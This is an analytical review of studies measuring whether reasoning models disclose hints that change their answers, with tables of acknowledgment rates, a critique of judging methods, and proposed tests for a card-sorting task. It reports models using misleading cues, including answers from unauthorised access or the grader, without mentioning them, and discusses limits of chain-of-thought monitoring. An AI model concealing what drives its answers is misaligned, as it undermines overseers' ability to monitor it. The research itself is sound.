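Young tested twelve open reasoning models from nine developers. Most of the models were newer than the two in Anthropic's study. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. For a given question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were sentences or tags in the prompt, and they changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in those cases relied on the hint.

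One study found that models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. QwQ-32B acknowledged the hint in 56% of cases and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think in 81%, though both have 32 billion parameters.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged a hint from unauthorised access 79% of the time, but a supposed earlier answer of their own only 36%. Young suggests that admitting to social pressure is harder for models than discussing rule-breaking. The wording of the hints could also explain much of the difference. The unauthorised-access hint told the model that it should use the information, while the earlier-answer hint told it to "reason independently" before inviting it to consider that answer. The second wording gave a model that followed the hint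 some reason not to write that it had.

The sixth hint put the target answer first in the list and added no text. Answers switched to the target in only 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%, and Young left this hint out of his analysis of the reasoning. He attributed every switch to the hint, without repeating the original question to see how often answers changed without it. With so few switches, ordinary inconsistency could account for many of them.

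The position hint and the supposed earlier answer are the closest of Young's hints to what might influence a model sorting cards. The model could favour a key card because of its place in the list or because an earlier match to it was right. Young's results are least reassuring for these two influences, since models rarely acknowledged the supposed earlier answer and he couldn't score the position hint at all. The earlier-answer hint is only a loose parallel, though, because the earlier success in card sorting is real and involves a different card.

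Young also searched for keywords separately in the models' long reasoning and in their final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He describes this as suppression, but his instructions asked for the final answer as a single letter, which leaves no room to mention a hint. In card sorting, the difference is a reason to read the full reasoning where it's available, not just a short summary before the choice.

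Hint tests also discard every case in which the answer doesn't change. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (2025), Meek, Sprejer and colleagues found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many models didn't mention the cue in these cases either. This omission is less worrying, since a cue that didn't change the answer arguably doesn't belong in an explanation. The cue may still have made the model less certain, though, which the final answer wouldn't show.

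### What counts as mentioning a hint

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study and 75% of the time in Young's. The higher rate doesn't mean the model had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, he may have tested a different version of R1, and the two studies judged the reasoning differently.

The last of these differences can have a large effect by itself. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, had three automatic judges assess the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. When three language models also voted on the cases without a keyword, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave the 69.7% reported above. (The keyword figure is uncertain, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%.)

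| Type of hint | Cases | Keywords, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer that the grading program expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

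The choice of judge can also change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve models with the combined method and seventh with Claude as the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

Most of the disagreement between the keyword search and Claude concerns reasoning that mentions a hint without relying on it. In Young's example, a model mentions the professor's suggestion, then writes that its own careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Claude doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Claude's verdict seems better here, since the model had given a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion. The mention is still enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present.

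A card-sorting examiner would have to decide whether mentioning an influence counts as disclosing it. If a model writes "The green stars were right last time, but I'm matching by shape", it has mentioned the earlier success but denied that it affected the choice. The examiner should count mentions and admissions separately. Otherwise, two studies might use the same replies, with one reporting that the model nearly always discloses an influence and the other that it rarely does.

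### Hints that work through the written steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. They argue that a written explanation has to leave things out, and that a hint can shape the written steps, which then lead to the answer. In that case, the text would be incomplete but would still describe part of what produced the answer.

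They ran hint tests with three types of cue: a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata, and black squares that marked the right answer in worked examples and the target answer in the new question. They then applied a version of Lanham and colleagues' dots test to the texts that didn't mention the hint. The table shows the results for their two largest models on one set of science questions, with percentages calculated from their counts.

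| Model and hint | Answers that moved to the hint | Text doesn't mention the hint | Of these, dots change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, professor | 84 | 55 (65%) | 31 of 55 (56%) |
| Qwen3-32B, metadata | 156 | 147 (94%) | 36 of 146 (25%) |
| Qwen3-32B, black squares | 65 | 65 (100%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, professor | 174 | 120 (69%) | 15 of 120 (13%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, metadata | 488 | 471 (97%) | 1 of 471 (0.2%) |

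The black squares that Qwen did not mention often influenced its answer partly through the written reasoning. When Llama found the answer in the metadata, the written reasoning had almost no effect on its choice, as one would expect if the model wrote it to justify an answer already settled.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect goes through the text. Let *p*(input, text) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading an input and a piece of reasoning. "Old" reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and "new" reasoning is what it wrote with the hint. Then

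direct effect = *p*(hint, old) − *p*(no hint, old)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new) − *p*(no hint, old)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with neither change, 40% when the examiner adds only the hint, and 35% when the examiner swaps in only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. When the hint was the professor's opinion, all three smaller models showed an indirect effect clearly above zero on all three sets of questions, even though the new reasoning never used the hint's words. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata, while the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares.

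This shows that a hint can influence the answer through the written steps, but not that the steps explain that influence well. Reasoning that argues for C will tend to push a model towards C, whatever prompted the model to write it, and a reader still doesn't find out about the professor.

Another of Zaman and Srivastava's measures is weaker evidence. They had the models answer each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* replies would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance for the small model Gemma 3 4B reached about 90% with 16 replies, and they take the rise as a sign that single replies are merely incomplete. But Gemma already mentioned the professor in 17% to 20% of single replies. If each of 16 replies independently has a 17% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.83¹⁶, or about 95%. The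 rise therefore adds little to what the single replies had shown. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chance barely rose for metadata and black squares, which they wouldn't expect if mentions were random, but a low starting rate also explains this. Gemma mentioned the metadata hint in fewer than 1% of single replies, and at 0.5% the chance over 16 replies would be only about 8%.

Their judge also got many individual texts wrong, although its overall rate was about right. Their figures for a sample of 100 imply that people found 16 texts that acknowledged the hint and the judge found 14, but only five texts were in both groups. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test on texts without any of the hint's words and found the same pattern.

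Suppose the position of a key card leads a model to write "shape", and the word "shape" then leads it to choose the green stars. The model's text correctly reports the rule it followed, which is enough for someone who wants to know how it sorted this card. But the text leaves out the influence of the key card's position, which a reader would need to know about to predict which rule the model will try after the next change.

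### Cues that take reasoning to use

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative even when it is not strictly faithful. According to its *June-August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using one.

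Showing the use of a clue is a lower standard than admitting its influence, but it is often more useful because a monitor can notice a model decoding a clue even if the model credits its answer to something else. However, the finding is limited to clues that take reasoning to use. Using the letter C in a question's metadata takes no reasoning, and neither does habitually choosing the first key card. A model that counted its correct matches to predict the next rule change would be more likely to show the counting in its text.

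### Cues that a card sorter might leave out

None of the card-sorting studies covered here tests whether a model's written reasoning mentions influences like the ones below. The controls are proposals, although some researchers have varied one or two of these features for other reasons.

| Possible influence | How it could steer a choice | Proposed control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of a key card | The model favours the key card listed first | Reorder the key cards in copies of the same session |
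| Label of a key card | "Four" on the new card leads to option 4 | Use letters as labels and shuffle the key cards |
| Key card last rewarded | The model returns to the key card that was last right | Change which key card the last correct match used |
| Order of features in the instructions | "Number, colour or shape" leads the model to try number first | Vary the order between copies |
| Order of rules in the published test | The model tries shape after colour because the published test does | Start sessions with different rules and compare the first switch |
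| Length of a correct run | The model expects a change after ten correct matches | Vary the length and look for switches before any error |

Option labels can make a model appear to follow a rule that it isn't using. The key cards are usually ordered from one figure to four, so each card's option number matches its number of figures. A model that has to reply with an option number could copy the "4" from "triangle green 4" and be right whenever the rule is number. Its statement "the rule is number" would agree with every choice, even though it had never compared the new card with a key card. Copying would not work if the card with four blue circles were option B.

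The published test usually cycles through colour, shape and number in that order. Hao and colleagues used a new order of rules in each session, so knowledge of the usual order couldn't have helped their models much on average. It could still have influenced which rule they tried first after an error. An examiner could test this by starting some sessions with each rule and looking at the first switch. If the published order influences a model, it should try shape after colour, number after shape, and colour after number. If the model is just biased towards shape, it should try shape after number as well. Later switches are harder to interpret, because a model may reasonably try a rule that hasn't been used yet.

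Hao and colleagues' alien-planet version still changes the rule after ten correct matches in a row, so it doesn't control for a model having learned to expect a change at that point. Such a model could abandon a rule right after its tenth success. If it wrote "I'll try something new" as it did so, the text would mention the switch but not the counting that led to it.

### A hint test with two histories

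The most recently rewarded key card is the easiest of these influences to test without adding an artificial hint. After nine correct matches by colour, the program makes two copies of the session and deals a different tenth card in each before the rule changes.

| Step | Copy A | Copy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenth correct match by colour | one green cross with the green stars | one yellow circle with the yellow crosses |
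| Next match by colour, now "wrong" | two red crosses with the red triangle | the same |
| New card | three blue stars | the same |
| Shape would send it to | green stars, the key card last rewarded | green stars |
| Number would send it to | yellow crosses | yellow crosses, the key card last rewarded |

Shape and number fit the feedback equally well in both copies. The new card shares no feature with either version of the tenth card, so the model can't be copying a match from a similar card. If the last success has no influence, the model should choose the green stars about equally often in A and B.

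Suppose the model chooses the green stars in 130 of 200 A copies and 70 of 200 B copies, and the yellow crosses in the rest. The last success has then shifted the rate of choosing green stars by 30 percentage points (65% versus 35%), even if agreement is 100%.

The examiner would next read the pairs in which the model chose the green stars in A and the yellow crosses in B. If the model's choices in the two copies vary independently, there should be about 85 such pairs, and about 25 in which the choices differ the other way, against the cue. Those 25 can only be due to chance, so roughly 25 of the 85 probably are too. If the model mentions the earlier success in 12 of the 85 pairs, the raw rate is 14%, but if all 12 are among the 60 or so pairs that the cue changed, the rate among those is 20%. The same correction would raise the rates in a quiz study that attributes every changed answer to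 the hint.

A model might leave out the earlier success because the prompt never asked about it. Hao and colleagues requested a hypothesis and a justification, and "The rule is shape, and the new card shows stars" supplies both. The examiner could also ask why the model is trying shape before number. A model that picks at random could fairly answer "No particular reason." "Shape seems more likely" would be an invented reason, because the feedback doesn't support it. The extra question might change which rule the model tries, so the examiner should run the 200 pairs with and without it.
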